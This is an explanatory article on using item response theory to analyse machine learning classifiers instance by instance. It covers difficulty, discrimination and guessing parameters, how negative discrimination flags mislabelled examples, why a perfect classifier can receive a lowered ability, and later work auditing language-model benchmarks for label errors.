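# Item response theory for analysing machine learning classifiers at the instance level

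## How the method treats classifiers as test takers

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models from educational testing. An IRT model uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Since 2015, a group of researchers in Spain and Brazil has applied these models to machine learning. Classifiers, programs that assign each example to one of several classes, are the test takers, and individual labelled examples are the questions. The aim is to learn more from an experiment than the share of examples each classifier got right.

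That share, the accuracy, does not show which examples a classifier got wrong, or why. Suppose two classifiers each label 180 of 200 examples correctly. Both have an accuracy of 90%, but one may have missed 20 examples that nearly every other classifier also missed, while the other missed 20 that most classifiers labelled correctly. *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, a paper by Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues for the 2016 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI), starts from cases where the best techniques fail and simpler ones succeed. Such a failure could mean that the problem is pathological or that the techniques have a gap, and an aggregate score does not show which.

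One remedy is to score the examples too. Machine learning researchers call a labelled example in a dataset an instance, and an earlier measure, instance hardness, is roughly the average error of a varied set of classifiers on that instance. This helps, but an average doesn't show which classifiers got the instance right. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out that if only 10% did, they may be a random mix of good and bad classifiers or the most competent ones in the set. The instance is a useful test of quality in the second case, but may be little more than noise in the first.

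### The model

Researchers in educational testing faced this problem decades earlier. Classical test theory measures people by their total score, which works well enough when everybody answers the same questions. IRT instead models each answer separately. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) traces IRT's foundations to work by Rasch in 1960 and by Lord and Novick in 1968, and credits Birnbaum, also in 1968, with the two models that matter most here. International school assessments such as PISA now rely on IRT for their analysis.

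In the vocabulary of IRT a question is an item and whoever answers it is a respondent. Birnbaum's three-parameter logistic model (3PL) gives the probability P that a respondent answers an item correctly:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The symbol θ (theta) stands for the respondent's ability, and the other three describe the item. Difficulty, b, is the point on the ability scale where the curve is centred. Discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance of success changes around that point. The guessing parameter, c, is the curve's lower limit, which is the modelled chance of success for a respondent of very low ability. In a school test with four options per question, c should be about 0.25.

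The item characteristic curve plots P against θ for one item. The example curve in the ECAI paper has a = 2, b = 3 and c = 0.1. A respondent with ability 2, one unit below the difficulty, has a success probability of 0.1 + 0.9/(1 + e²), or about 0.21. At ability 3, equal to the difficulty, the exponential is 1 and P is 0.1 + 0.9/2 = 0.55. At ability 4, P is about 0.89, so most of the change happens within one unit either side of b. The slope at b is a(1 − c)/4, here 0.45, and some analysts report this slope instead of a as the discrimination. Setting c to zero gives the two-parameter model (2PL), in which a respondent whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Fixing a as well gives the one-parameter or Rasch model.

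Ability θ and difficulty b enter the formula only through their difference, θ − b, so adding 5 to every ability and difficulty would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every a would also leave them unchanged. Analysts therefore fix the scale by convention, usually by giving abilities a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An ability of 1 then means one standard deviation above the population average, so abilities are only relative to that population, including when it is a pool of classifiers assembled by a researcher.

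The model also assumes that one number per respondent captures everything about the respondent that affects success, and that once this number is fixed, answers to different items are statistically independent. Chen and colleagues add that educational testers usually assume a positive a, so that abler respondents always do better. Livingston (2020), in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, notes that many real tests violate the single-ability assumption and that IRT can still work well on them. The independence assumption is less likely to hold for datasets than for a well-edited exam, because neighbouring instances resemble one another and a classifier that misjudges one region will tend to misclassify several of them.

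How does any of this separate two classifiers with the same accuracy? Martínez-Plumed and colleagues explain it by difficulty: respondents who tend to get the hardest items right receive high abilities. The formula supports a more qualified statement. In the 2PL, the ability that makes a respondent's answers most probable is the θ that solves

Σ aᵢxᵢ = Σ aᵢPᵢ(θ)

where the sums run over the items and xᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The right-hand side is the same function for every respondent. The particular items a respondent got right enter only on the left, weighted by discrimination, and difficulty does not appear there at all. If every item had the same a, two classifiers with 180 correct answers would receive the same ability however hard their 180 instances were.

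In an example from Rizopoulos (2006), using *ltm*, 1,000 people answered five questions from a law school admission test. Under a model with equal discriminations, everyone with exactly one right answer gets an ability of −1.439, whether the question was easy or hard. Difficulty matters a little when the guessing parameter is above zero, because a right answer to an item far above the respondent's level then counts for less, since it was probably luck. IRT therefore adds information beyond accuracy largely through discrimination, so the estimates of a deserve the closest scrutiny.

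### Estimating both sides from one table

The data are a table with one row per respondent, one column per item, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell. Estimation is difficult because the respondents' abilities and the item parameters are both unknown. If the abilities were known, an analyst could fit each item's curve separately by maximum likelihood, choosing the a, b and c that make the observed answers most probable. The analyst could find each respondent's ability the same way if the curves were known.

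Birnbaum's solution was to alternate between fitting the item curves and estimating the abilities. The analyst starts with rough abilities, such as the number of right answers, and fits all the item curves as if those abilities were correct. The analyst then holds the curves fixed, re-estimates the abilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. The calculation uses only the data in the table, so nobody has to say beforehand which respondents are good.

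Martínez-Plumed and colleagues write that they fitted their models with ltm, a package for the statistical language R, and that ltm implements this method of Birnbaum's. The package's documentation describes a different procedure. According to Rizopoulos, who wrote the package, ltm uses marginal maximum likelihood, which treats the respondents as a random sample from a population whose abilities follow a standard normal distribution. For each respondent, ltm averages the probability of the observed answers over all possible abilities, weighted by that distribution, then searches for the item parameters that maximise these averages. A separate function then computes the respondents' abilities with the item curves fixed. By default, according to Rizopoulos's package manual, it returns the most probable ability given both the answers and the normal distribution.

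The confusion probably comes from the name "Birnbaum". In the R Documentation entry for the relevant function, *Birnbaum's Three Parameter Model*, the name refers to the 3PL formula, and the fitting method is again marginal maximum likelihood. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) conflate the two methods in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*. They describe the alternating loop, add that ltm repeats it 1,000 times, and then describe the fit as marginal maximum likelihood. In R Documentation, 1,000 is a default limit on the steps of the numerical optimiser, which does not alternate.

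The mix-up may not matter much for the item parameters. Birnbaum's approach has a known flaw, which is that with a fixed set of items, the estimates do not converge on the true values however many respondents are added. *Estimation Methods for Item Factor Analysis* (2020) attributes this to the number of unknowns, since each new respondent adds another ability to estimate. But Chen and colleagues note that the two approaches approximate each other when there are many respondents and many items, and a table of 128 classifiers by 200 instances is at least moderately large in both directions.

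The normal distribution matters more for the abilities, above all at the extremes. If every discrimination is positive, the equation above has no solution for a respondent with a perfect record, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of ability is infinite. The normal distribution keeps the estimate finite. In the law school example, people with five right answers out of five get 0.593 and people with none get −1.910. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues do not state in the paper which scoring option they used. If they used the default, every ability they report has been drawn somewhat towards the average. The effect would be strongest for two respondents in the pool, one always right and one always wrong.

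The method also has little data for estimating each instance's three parameters, because each classifier gives only one response per instance. According to Livingston, most experts would accept no fewer than about 150 responses per item for the one-parameter model, 250 for the two-parameter model, and more for the three-parameter model. A pool of 128 classifiers falls below all three minimums. It is also less varied than 128 people would be, because many of the classifiers use the same technique at different settings and presumably make many of the same mistakes. 3PL fits also often fail to converge or get stuck at a boundary, especially in the guessing parameter, according to R Documentation.

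Like the classifier experiments, AI evaluation in general has few respondents and many items. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated this situation across 18,000 conditions, using item parameters and ability distributions from six benchmarks for language models. Classical estimation tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The tools that did scale could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or their abilities were far from normally distributed. These results are a reason to trust the broad patterns in the classifier experiments more than the exact parameters of any single instance, though they don't invalidate the experiments.

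### From random forests to a mixed pool

An item can be a single instance or a whole dataset, which a classifier passes or fails. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues use instances and leave datasets for later. Their choice goes back to a preliminary paper that Prudêncio, Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Usó presented in Porto in September 2015 at LMCE, a workshop on learning over multiple contexts. All the respondents in that study were random forests, classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees, and they differed only in the number of trees. As expected, ability rose smoothly with the number of trees. The researchers had also hoped to connect the guessing parameter to the proportions of the classes, but they could not make sense of the parameter. Because the pool contained only one technique, the study could not show how IRT would behave with classifiers that fail in different ways.

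The ECAI paper widened the pool to 128 classifiers from 15 families, including decision trees, rule learners, neural networks, support vector machines, nearest-neighbour methods and random forests. Fifteen techniques at their default settings would have been far too few, so the researchers varied each one's parameters to produce several models per family.

To these they added seven artificial classifiers, which learn nothing:

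- an optimal classifier, which looks up the true label and is always right;
- a pessimal classifier, which looks it up and is always wrong;
- a majority-class and a minority-class classifier, each of which gives the same answer to every instance;
- three random classifiers, which draw labels in proportion to the class frequencies, three of them so that the researchers could see how much chance alone moves the estimates.

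Their value is that everybody knows in advance how good they are. In a school test nobody has independent access to a pupil's true ability, so an odd estimate is hard to recognise as odd. Here the researchers could check the psychometric reading against respondents of known quality, and it was these that exposed its main failures, including an optimal classifier that did not come out on top. (The paper is not clear on how many respondents there were in all. It lists the seven in addition to the 128, but later gives 128 as the number of estimated abilities.)

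The answers came from 10-fold cross-validation, which splits a dataset into ten parts and tests the classifier on each part in turn after training it on the other nine. The answer for each instance comes from a model that was not trained on it, which keeps memorised labels out of the table. Each "respondent" is therefore ten models trained with the same technique and settings, so an ability estimate describes the technique more than any one trained model.

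Martínez-Plumed and colleagues analysed nine datasets separately, fitting one 3PL curve per instance. One of them, Cassini, is an artificial dataset with 200 instances, two attributes and three classes. The researchers added 10% random noise to it, so they knew which instances were noise before fitting the model. Because Cassini has only two attributes, a reader can see on a plot where each instance lies. The other eight are real datasets from the public UCI repository, which machine learning researchers have long used for comparisons. The paper reports only one of the eight in detail, Heart-Statlog, which has 270 instances of heart disease data, 13 attributes and two classes. The researchers put the code and the remaining results online.

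Martínez-Plumed, Prudencio and colleagues (2019) published a journal version, *Item response theory in AI*, in *Artificial Intelligence*. Its abstract again maps instances to items and classifiers to respondents, and again describes experiments on a range of datasets and classification methods. It gives more prominence to how the IRT parameters relate to existing measures of instance hardness, and to comparing classifiers through classifier characteristic curves, which plot a classifier's accuracy against the difficulty or discrimination of the instances.

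## What difficulty, discrimination and guessing mean for an instance

The 3PL model describes each instance by its difficulty, discrimination and guessing parameters, which are named for their roles in exams taken by people. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues examined whether these names still fit when the test takers are classifiers. Difficulty kept most of its meaning but added little to existing measures, and guessing lost its meaning altogether. Discrimination was the most useful parameter, mainly because of items with negative discrimination, which educational testers treat as defective.

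### Difficulty and instance hardness

Smith, Martinez and Giraud-Carrier (2014) introduced instance hardness in *An Instance Level Analysis of Data Complexity*. It averages, across algorithms, either plain errors or, more finely, one minus the probability that each algorithm gives to the correct label. They ran nine algorithms on more than 190,000 instances from 64 datasets. For 17.5% of the instances, at least half of the algorithms were wrong, and for 2.3%, all nine were. They also looked for causes, using measures such as the share of an instance's nearest neighbours that have a different label. The main cause was class overlap, where instances of different classes have similar attributes.

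IRT difficulty adds little to the share of classifiers that get an instance right. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues report that the two correlate well, and they concede that IRT is "overkill" for anyone who wants difficulty alone.

Difficulty is more informative when read together with discrimination. For example, three instances that only 10% of the pool gets right each have a hardness of 0.9. This example assumes that abilities follow a standard normal distribution and that the guessing parameter c is zero.

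- If the ablest 10% succeed, the curve rises steeply at the ability that separates them from the rest. Discrimination is large and positive, and b is about 1.28.
- If a random 10% succeed, the curve is almost flat at 0.1. The formula can only produce such a curve with a tiny a and an enormous b, such as a = 0.1 and b = 22.
- If the weakest 10% succeed, the curve falls steeply. Discrimination is large and negative, and b is about −1.28.

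The three cases can be told apart by their discrimination but not by their hardness. In the last case, the difficulty of −1.28 is misleading because it would normally indicate an easy instance, yet 90% of the classifiers in the pool misclassify this one.

The same thing happens with estimated parameters. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give the parameters of six instances from the artificial Cassini dataset. The last two columns below show the results of applying the 3PL formula to those parameters for a weak classifier (θ = −2) and an average one (θ = 0).

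| Instance | Guessing c | Difficulty b | Discrimination a | P at θ = −2 | P at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.18 | −1.06 | 18.70 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| b | 0.71 | 0.89 | 13.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| c | 0.00 | −2.12 | 6.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| d | 0.05 | −0.03 | 5.11 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| e | 0.00 | −1.00 | −1.57 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| f | 0.00 | −2.11 | −1.71 | 0.45 | 0.03 |

Instance "b" has the highest difficulty of the six, but an average classifier is more likely to get "b" right than "d", because the curve for "b" never drops below 0.71. Instances "c" and "f" have almost the same difficulty, but an average classifier nearly always gets "c" right and "f" wrong. Difficulty is straightforward to interpret only for instances with a positive slope and a low guessing parameter, although Martínez-Plumed and colleagues write that it has no interpretation problems.

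### Negative discrimination and wrong labels

Some of the positive discrimination values are very large. On instance "a", most of the rise in the probability of a correct classification, from 0.18 to 1, happens within a quarter of a unit of ability. Values this large are imprecise because, if every classifier above a certain ability succeeds, making the curve steeper there never worsens the fit, so the data put no upper limit on discrimination.

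The sign turned out to matter more than the size. Of the 200 Cassini instances, 180 had positive discrimination and 20 had negative discrimination, which means that weaker classifiers did better on them. Instance "e" is one of the 20. With a = −1.57, b = −1.00 and c = 0, the chance of success at ability −2 is

1 / (1 + exp(1.57 × (−2 + 1))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.57)) ≈ 0.83.

The probability of a correct answer is 0.5 at ability −1 and 1/(1 + e^1.57), or about 0.17, at ability 0. Educational testers call items like this, where the probability falls as ability rises, "abstruse" or "idiosyncratic", and commonly remove them from a test. In Cassini, fitting the model to a table of right and wrong answers identified 20 such instances, which were exactly the ones the researchers had deliberately mislabelled.

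Martínez-Plumed and colleagues explain why a wrong label can produce a falling curve by imagining two instances of a two-class problem with identical features and opposite labels. A classifier sees only the features, so it gives both the same answer and is right about exactly one of them. At every ability the two chances of success therefore add up to 1:

P₁(θ) = 1 − P₂(θ)

If two instances have the same features but opposite labels, one instance's curve falls wherever the other's rises, and by the same amount. In the 2PL model, the two instances have the same difficulty b, and their discriminations a differ only in sign. If abler classifiers tend to predict the true class, the mislabelled instance has the falling curve.

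Real experiments only approximate this. In cross-validation, the twins may fall in different folds, so different trained models classify them. A nearest-neighbour classifier could then match each twin to the other one in its training data, which has the opposite label, and get both wrong. The artificial optimal classifier gets both right because it looks up the labels.

The sign of an instance's discrimination also depends on the other instances. Reversing the sign of every ability, difficulty and discrimination leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the formula alone doesn't determine which end of the scale represents high ability. The natural choice is the direction that gives most instances rising curves. A negative discrimination then means that an instance's curve falls while most others rise, which is evidence of a wrong label only if most labels are right.

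*β³-IRT* (Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues, 2019) uses a model fitted to the probability a classifier gives to the correct class, instead of whether its answer is right or wrong. The researchers trained 12 classifiers and then flipped 20% of the labels in the test data. On images of handwritten 3s and 5s, most instances with negative discrimination had flipped labels, and no instance had negative discrimination when no labels were flipped. Some instances that had high difficulty when discrimination was held fixed had low difficulty when it could be negative.

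However, their method needed training data with very few wrong labels. Classifiers that learn from wrong labels have distorted abilities, which makes errors in the test data hard to find. The method still worked on Cassini, which had noise in its training data too, presumably because the dataset has only two attributes and 10% noise did not mislead the better classifiers. The method may tolerate less noise in a dataset with more attributes and less distinct classes. The estimated discrimination can also have the wrong sign. *β⁴-IRT* (2023) points out that such errors hinder the search for noisy instances, and introduces a revised model that recovers the signs more reliably.

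### Negative discrimination with correct labels

Heart-Statlog, the heart disease dataset, is a harder case because the researchers planted no noise in it. Some of its instances still had negative discrimination. According to Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, these usually lay in regions dominated by the other class. (They judged this from a plot that compresses 13 attributes into two dimensions, so the evidence is weaker than for Cassini, where the plot shows everything.)

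Some of these labels may be wrong because of errors in the original data, but correct labels can produce the same pattern. Suppose 80% of the patients with a certain set of readings are healthy. The most accurate prediction for all of them is "healthy", so the best classifiers will misclassify the 20% who are ill, while a weak classifier that guesses at random will get some of them right. The curve for an ill patient in this group therefore falls as ability rises, even though the diagnosis is correct. Smith and colleagues found that class overlap is the main source of hardness, which suggests that such cases are common in real datasets.

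Martínez-Plumed and colleagues acknowledge that someone who deletes every instance with negative discrimination can't be sure whether the deleted instances are noise or odd instances with correct labels. A negative value is therefore a reason to check a label, but checking it requires information that isn't in the table of answers.

### Finding label errors in language model benchmarks

Researchers who evaluate language models have since used negative discrimination to choose which items people should check. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) describes work by Rodriguez and colleagues on SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark. They found far more annotation errors among items with negative discrimination, and among items where the IRT model predicted the answers wrongly. The nessie software library for detecting annotation errors includes a detector that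 fits a 2PL model and flags every instance with a negative discrimination parameter *a*.

Such a search also finds faults other than wrong labels. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used a simpler signal than a fitted curve: the average correlation between the models' answers to one item and their answers to each of the others. If a single ability explains the answers and more able models do better on every item, these correlations can't be negative. Human reviewers examined the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the 50 were flawed.

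The automatic grader for one item in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". A prompt in a safety benchmark used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better. Truong and colleagues also show that sound items can have negative correlations when a benchmark measures several skills and its items draw on them very differently.

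Land and Bikel (2026) ran the largest test so far in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. They collected 114 models' answers to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. In four of the benchmarks, a model must pick the best of two or more responses to a prompt. The other three consist of multiple-choice questions on maths and science.

Their method doesn't look for a negative a. It adds a fourth parameter to the 3PL, an upper limit d:

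P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

In educational testing, setting the upper limit d slightly below 1 allows for careless slips by able people. Land and Bikel keep the discrimination parameter a positive and fit each item's curve twice, first with d fixed at 1, so that the curve rises from c to 1 as ability grows, and then with d fixed at 0, so that it falls from c to 0. They subtract the average log-likelihood of the first fit from that of the second, and a positive result means the falling curve fits the answers better. Such negative items can distort ability estimates, so they first estimate the models' abilities from the 16,300 items that agree with the overall ranking, and hold those abilities fixed.

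A curve that falls to zero is much the same as a negative slope. The upper limit is still worth testing, partly because a 2PL or 3PL can account for the best models repeatedly missing the labelled answer only through discrimination or difficulty, where a wrong label is hard to tell from a hard item. An upper limit near zero means that the labelled answer stays unlikely however able the model is.

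When Land and Bikel estimated d freely, the estimates bunched at the extremes. Of the 19,164 items they fitted, 12,357 had a d above 0.999, which gives a reviewer no useful order for checking them. The search could also settle on a poor solution. For one mislabelled item it returned d = 0.73, although a falling curve fitted better. Comparing two forced fits avoids this and gives every item a graded score.

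Among the 200 items with the highest scores, 95% were mislabelled, excluding items with no clear best answer. Ranking items by low discrimination in a plain 2PL gave 72.5%. The two methods were close for the first 100 items, at 98% and 95%, so nearly all of the gap comes from the second 100, where the figures work out to 92% and 50%. A much simpler score, based on how often the ten most able models disagreed with the label, reached 91.5% in the top 200. Most of the signal therefore comes from strong models disagreeing with the label, and curve fitting adds only a modest improvement.

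These percentages also depend on how Land and Bikel decided that a label was wrong. A full human review of about 20,000 items was impractical, so they had a language model, GPT-5.4, read other models' arguments for and against each label and judge whether it was correct. When they reviewed the top items by hand, they found that GPT-5.4 had caught many errors but had sometimes upheld a label where no single answer was best. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 respondents. Removing it barely changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out mistakes that strong models share. If they all give the same wrong answer, their answers put the item on the list, and GPT-5.4 may then repeat the mistake when it judges the label.

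The exception was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Land and Bikel treated its labels as correct because experts had written and checked the questions. The method still flagged six of its 165 items, one of them in the top 200. On these items, weak models seemed to answer almost at random, while strong ones converged on a plausible wrong option. This resembles the Heart-Statlog problem, in that the abler respondents agreed on a wrong answer. Land and Bikel conclude that response data can't distinguish this case from one where the label is wrong, and that a high score should only queue an item for review.

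The size of the pool also matters. Precision in the top 100 fell from 98% with 114 models to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. An item that every respondent answers the same way has no slope, so Land and Bikel removed 1,685 such items before fitting. They separately checked the 27 items that every model got wrong, not counting the six reward models, which are trained to score responses. Some of the clearest label errors may be among these 27 items, and simple instance hardness would find them.

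The flagged items can also help identify an unusual respondent. One reward model agreed with 78% of the suspect labels on the benchmarks that compare responses, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have included the benchmark data, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to those benchmarks.

### Guessing

By analogy with a pupil who picks exam answers at random, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues expected c to be one divided by the number of classes, or about 0.33 for Cassini. The estimates for instances "a" to "d" were 0.18, 0.71, 0.00 and 0.05, and those for the real datasets showed no pattern either.

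The analogy with test-takers who guess fails because a weak classifier usually doesn't guess. The majority-class classifier gets every instance of one class right and all the others wrong. The pessimal classifier is always wrong, even when there are only two classes. The lower end of an instance's curve therefore depends on which weak classifiers happen to be in the pool and which of them get that instance right.

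The three random classifiers do guess, so they provide a check. In Cassini, the class shares they draw from are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A random classifier is right when its choice matches the label. For the first class, the chance that an instance belongs to it and that the classifier also picks it is 0.4 × 0.4, and the other classes work the same way:

0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used the fitted curves to estimate each random classifier's chance of success on every instance, then averaged the results. The averages were 0.35, 0.36 and 0.36, almost exactly as expected.

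The curves were far off for single instances. A random classifier's true chance of classifying a Cassini instance correctly is 0.4 or 0.2, depending on the class, but the curves gave 0.18 for instance "a", 0.71 for "b", 0.5 for "c" and 0.06 for "d". The good average is also less impressive because the fitting procedure chooses each respondent's ability to make the predicted answers match the observed ones overall.

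Martínez-Plumed and colleagues conclude that the guessing parameter, c, has no connection with the class distribution and is best read as an extra degree of freedom that lets the logistic curve fit the answers more closely. That freedom can still be useful. When Land and Bikel fixed c at the level of chance in their own model, it hurt the detection of wrong labels more than any other restriction they tried. They note that c can fall below chance when most of the models choose the same wrong option.

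If the guessing parameter c can't mark the level of chance, random classifiers can be used instead. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggest shifting the scale so that random classifiers have an ability of zero. These classifiers have a 0.5 chance of getting instance "c" right, and because guessing is practically zero for that instance, their ability equals its difficulty, about −2.1. On the shifted scale, instance "c" would have a difficulty of about 0 and instance "b" a difficulty of about 3, and any classifier with a negative ability would rank below random guessing.

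## What ability means for a classifier

The most surprising result of the 2016 experiments by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues was that many classifiers had higher estimated abilities than the optimal classifier, an artificial classifier that is always right. The pessimal classifier, also artificial, did not have the lowest ability. The estimates were broadly sensible, since ability generally rose with accuracy, but instances with negative discrimination made them unreliable at the extremes.

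### Why a perfect record can lower ability

In the 2PL model with fixed item parameters, a respondent's most probable ability is the θ at which Σ aᵢPᵢ(θ) equals the sum of a over the items the respondent got right. Σ aᵢPᵢ(θ) increases with θ even when some discriminations are negative, because its slope is Σ aᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ), where the discriminations are squared. A larger sum of a over the right answers therefore means a higher ability. A right answer to an item with negative discrimination reduces this sum and so lowers the respondent's ability.

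The abilities below are estimated from three items with discriminations of 2, 1 and −1.5, all with difficulty 0. The estimates use a standard normal prior for ability, as in ltm's default scoring. The prior adds θ to Σ aᵢPᵢ(θ), which pulls the estimates towards zero but leaves their order unchanged.

| Items answered correctly | Sum of a | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 3 | 0.89 |
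| All three | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| None | 0 | −0.27 |
| Third only | −1.5 | −0.89 |

The perfect classifier ranks second, behind one that misses the third item. The classifier that gets every item wrong ranks third, ahead of one that is right only on the item that more able classifiers tend to miss.

This is a simplification, because Martínez-Plumed and colleagues fitted the 3PL. In that model, the weight of a right answer is a multiplied by (P − c)/(P(1 − c)), which varies with ability, so no single sum ranks all the classifiers. But as in the simpler model, if two classifiers differ only on one instance with a falling curve, the one that gets it right never receives the higher ability. The two falling Cassini curves with published parameters, "e" and "f", have guessing parameters of zero, so the multiplier is 1 and the weight is a.

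Instances "e" and "f" have discriminations of −1.57 and −1.71. If all 20 mislabelled Cassini instances were similar, agreeing with their labels would lower the optimal classifier's 2PL sum by about 33 points. A classifier that missed all 20 could also miss instance "a", which has a discrimination of 18.70, and still have a higher sum than the optimal classifier.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues explain the same mechanism using the curves. When an instance has a falling curve, the model predicts that a very able classifier will fail, but the optimal classifier succeeds. Lowering the optimal classifier's estimated ability brings the predicted answer closer to the observed one.

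### Is the demotion justified?

To check whether instances with negative discrimination were the cause, the researchers removed them and estimated all the parameters and abilities again. On both Cassini and Heart-Statlog, the optimal classifier then had the highest ability and the pessimal classifier the lowest. Accuracies also rose, to nearly 100% for some classifiers.

Both results largely follow from the procedure. When every discrimination is positive, a classifier that gets every instance right has the largest possible sum, and one that gets every instance wrong has the smallest. Accuracy rises because good classifiers usually got the deleted instances wrong. The second fit therefore confirms what caused the demotion, but it is not independent evidence that the new abilities measure quality better.

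An analyst can also prevent the demotion without deleting anything, by allowing only positive discriminations. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) does this for a benchmark called ProofGrid, by estimating the logarithm of *a* instead of *a* itself. It does so to stabilise a fit with only 24 language models and many more items. As a side effect, an answer marked right can never lower a model's ability, even when the answer key is wrong.

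Martínez-Plumed and colleagues concluded that they had been wrong to expect the optimal classifier to have the highest ability. They argue that a classifier with a perfect record has either been given a very simple dataset, overfitted the data or cheated, and that the optimal classifier cheats because it has access to the labels. When a dataset is noisy and other good classifiers fail on the noisy instances, they think it makes sense to lower the ability of a classifier that gets those instances right.

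The defence is convincing for Cassini. The optimal classifier is "always right" only in that it matches the labels, and 20 of the 200 labels are wrong. Scored against those labels, a classifier that predicted the true class of every instance would have an accuracy of 90%. It would get every rising instance right and every falling one wrong, and that pattern gives the highest possible ability.

For Heart-Statlog it is weaker, because correctly labelled instances can also have falling curves, such as ill patients whose readings usually belong to healthy people. Suppose a new classifier finds a combination of readings that identifies these patients. If the analyst scores it with the existing curves, each one it identifies lowers its ability, and it ranks below a classifier that calls everyone healthy. The curves would start to rise only if enough able classifiers in a later pool found the same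 pattern.

The defence leaves out the possibility that a classifier succeeds where others fail because it is better. An analyst can't use the table of answers to distinguish such a classifier from one that has seen the labels. A perfect record on noisy data is still a good reason to suspect a leak, but the analyst could flag the unusual pattern of answers without lowering the classifier's ability estimate. Ability is safest as a measure of quality when few instances have negative discrimination or when someone has checked the labels of those that do.

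Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggest that removing the negative instances may make ability more reliable than accuracy for choosing the best classifier, but they doubt that the same instances should be removed from training data. They leave firm conclusions to a more extensive analysis and prefer to compare classifiers across levels of difficulty and discrimination.

### Classifier characteristic curves

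The tool they propose for this comparison is the classifier characteristic curve, adapted from the person characteristic curve in IRT.

For Heart-Statlog, the researchers excluded the instances with negative discrimination, sorted the rest by difficulty and divided them into six bins of equal size. They then plotted the classifier's share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average difficulty. Because the curve shows observed frequencies, it need not follow the logistic formula.

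"Item response theory for analysing machine learning classifiers at the instance level" plots the curves for eight trained classifiers and a random one. In the two easiest bins, all the trained classifiers did well and their curves were roughly flat. The curves began to diverge in the third bin. J48, a decision tree, did very well on easy instances but had trouble with those of medium difficulty. In the fifth bin, the neural network and the support vector machine (SVM) were still right every time, while the two weakest methods, flexible discriminant analysis and recursive partitioning, had fallen to 0.81. In the hardest bin, the random forest led with 0.83, followed by the neural network with 0.81 and the SVM with 0.78.

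The order of the top three means little. Heart-Statlog has 270 instances, so each bin holds at most 45, and the gap between 0.83 and 0.78 is about two instances.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an instance from the two most similar training instances, had the most striking curve. It was the best classifier at low and medium difficulty but the second-worst in the hardest bin. Its overall accuracy of 0.93, not far below the neural network's 0.97, doesn't show this drop. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggest that IRT difficulty may be related to Thornton's separability index, the share of instances whose closest neighbours belong to the same class. If so, a hard instance would be one surrounded by instances of another class, which is where a nearest-neighbour method fails.

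The published accuracies seem to describe the filtered dataset, although the paper presents them as accuracies for Heart-Statlog. If the neural network made no mistakes in the first five bins and scored 0.81 in the sixth, its average would be 5.81/6, or 0.97, which is the published figure. The best classifiers would have lower accuracy on the full dataset, which includes the negative instances.

A second kind of curve has discrimination on the horizontal axis and includes instances with negative discrimination. The classifiers that did best on instances with positive discrimination generally did worst on those with negative discrimination. This was clearest for the SVM, whose errors were almost a marker for negative discrimination. The random classifier did best on the negative instances because its accuracy hardly depends on discrimination. Some of this reversal follows from the definition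 of negative discrimination, but its size still shows how much of a good classifier's error comes from instances that weak classifiers often get right.

Instances with very high discrimination separated the techniques most clearly. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues conclude that a few such instances may be enough to tell two classifiers apart, while more would be needed if their discrimination were medium.

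"Item response theory for analysing machine learning classifiers at the instance level" also suggests using the difficulty curves to choose a classifier for each new case, for example by avoiding nearest neighbours on hard instances. But IRT estimates an instance's difficulty from whether classifiers label it correctly, and a new instance has no known label to check against. The paper proposes comparing the predictions of several classifiers instead, or finding similar training instances whose difficulty is already known.

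### Ability depends on the pool

Adding other classifiers to the pool can change a classifier's ability, though not its accuracy. The new classifiers alter the fitted curves, which determine how much each right answer counts. If enough of the new classifiers succeed on an instance that the able classifiers used to miss, the instance's discrimination can change from negative to positive, so that a right answer raises ability instead of lowering it.

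Martínez-Plumed and colleagues see an advantage in measuring ability relative to a pool of classifiers. People usually choose a classifier from the methods in a standard machine learning suite, so if the pool contains a varied selection of those methods, ability relative to the pool is close to what they want to know. This argument is reasonable for a single choice from a stable set of methods, but it doesn't justify comparing abilities from different pools or treating an ability as a fixed property of a classifier.

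Two members of the team, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, later took the problem more seriously when they applied IRT to programs that play video games. They admitted that the dependence is hard to accept there. It is odd for a program's ability in a single-player game to change because somebody has submitted another program, whereas a chess player's rating naturally depends on the opponents. They recommend estimating the item parameters once, publishing them, and using them to score later entrants, re-estimating them only when the population has changed a good deal. They also suggest anchoring the scale with respondents whose relative quality is known, such as random forests with different numbers of trees.

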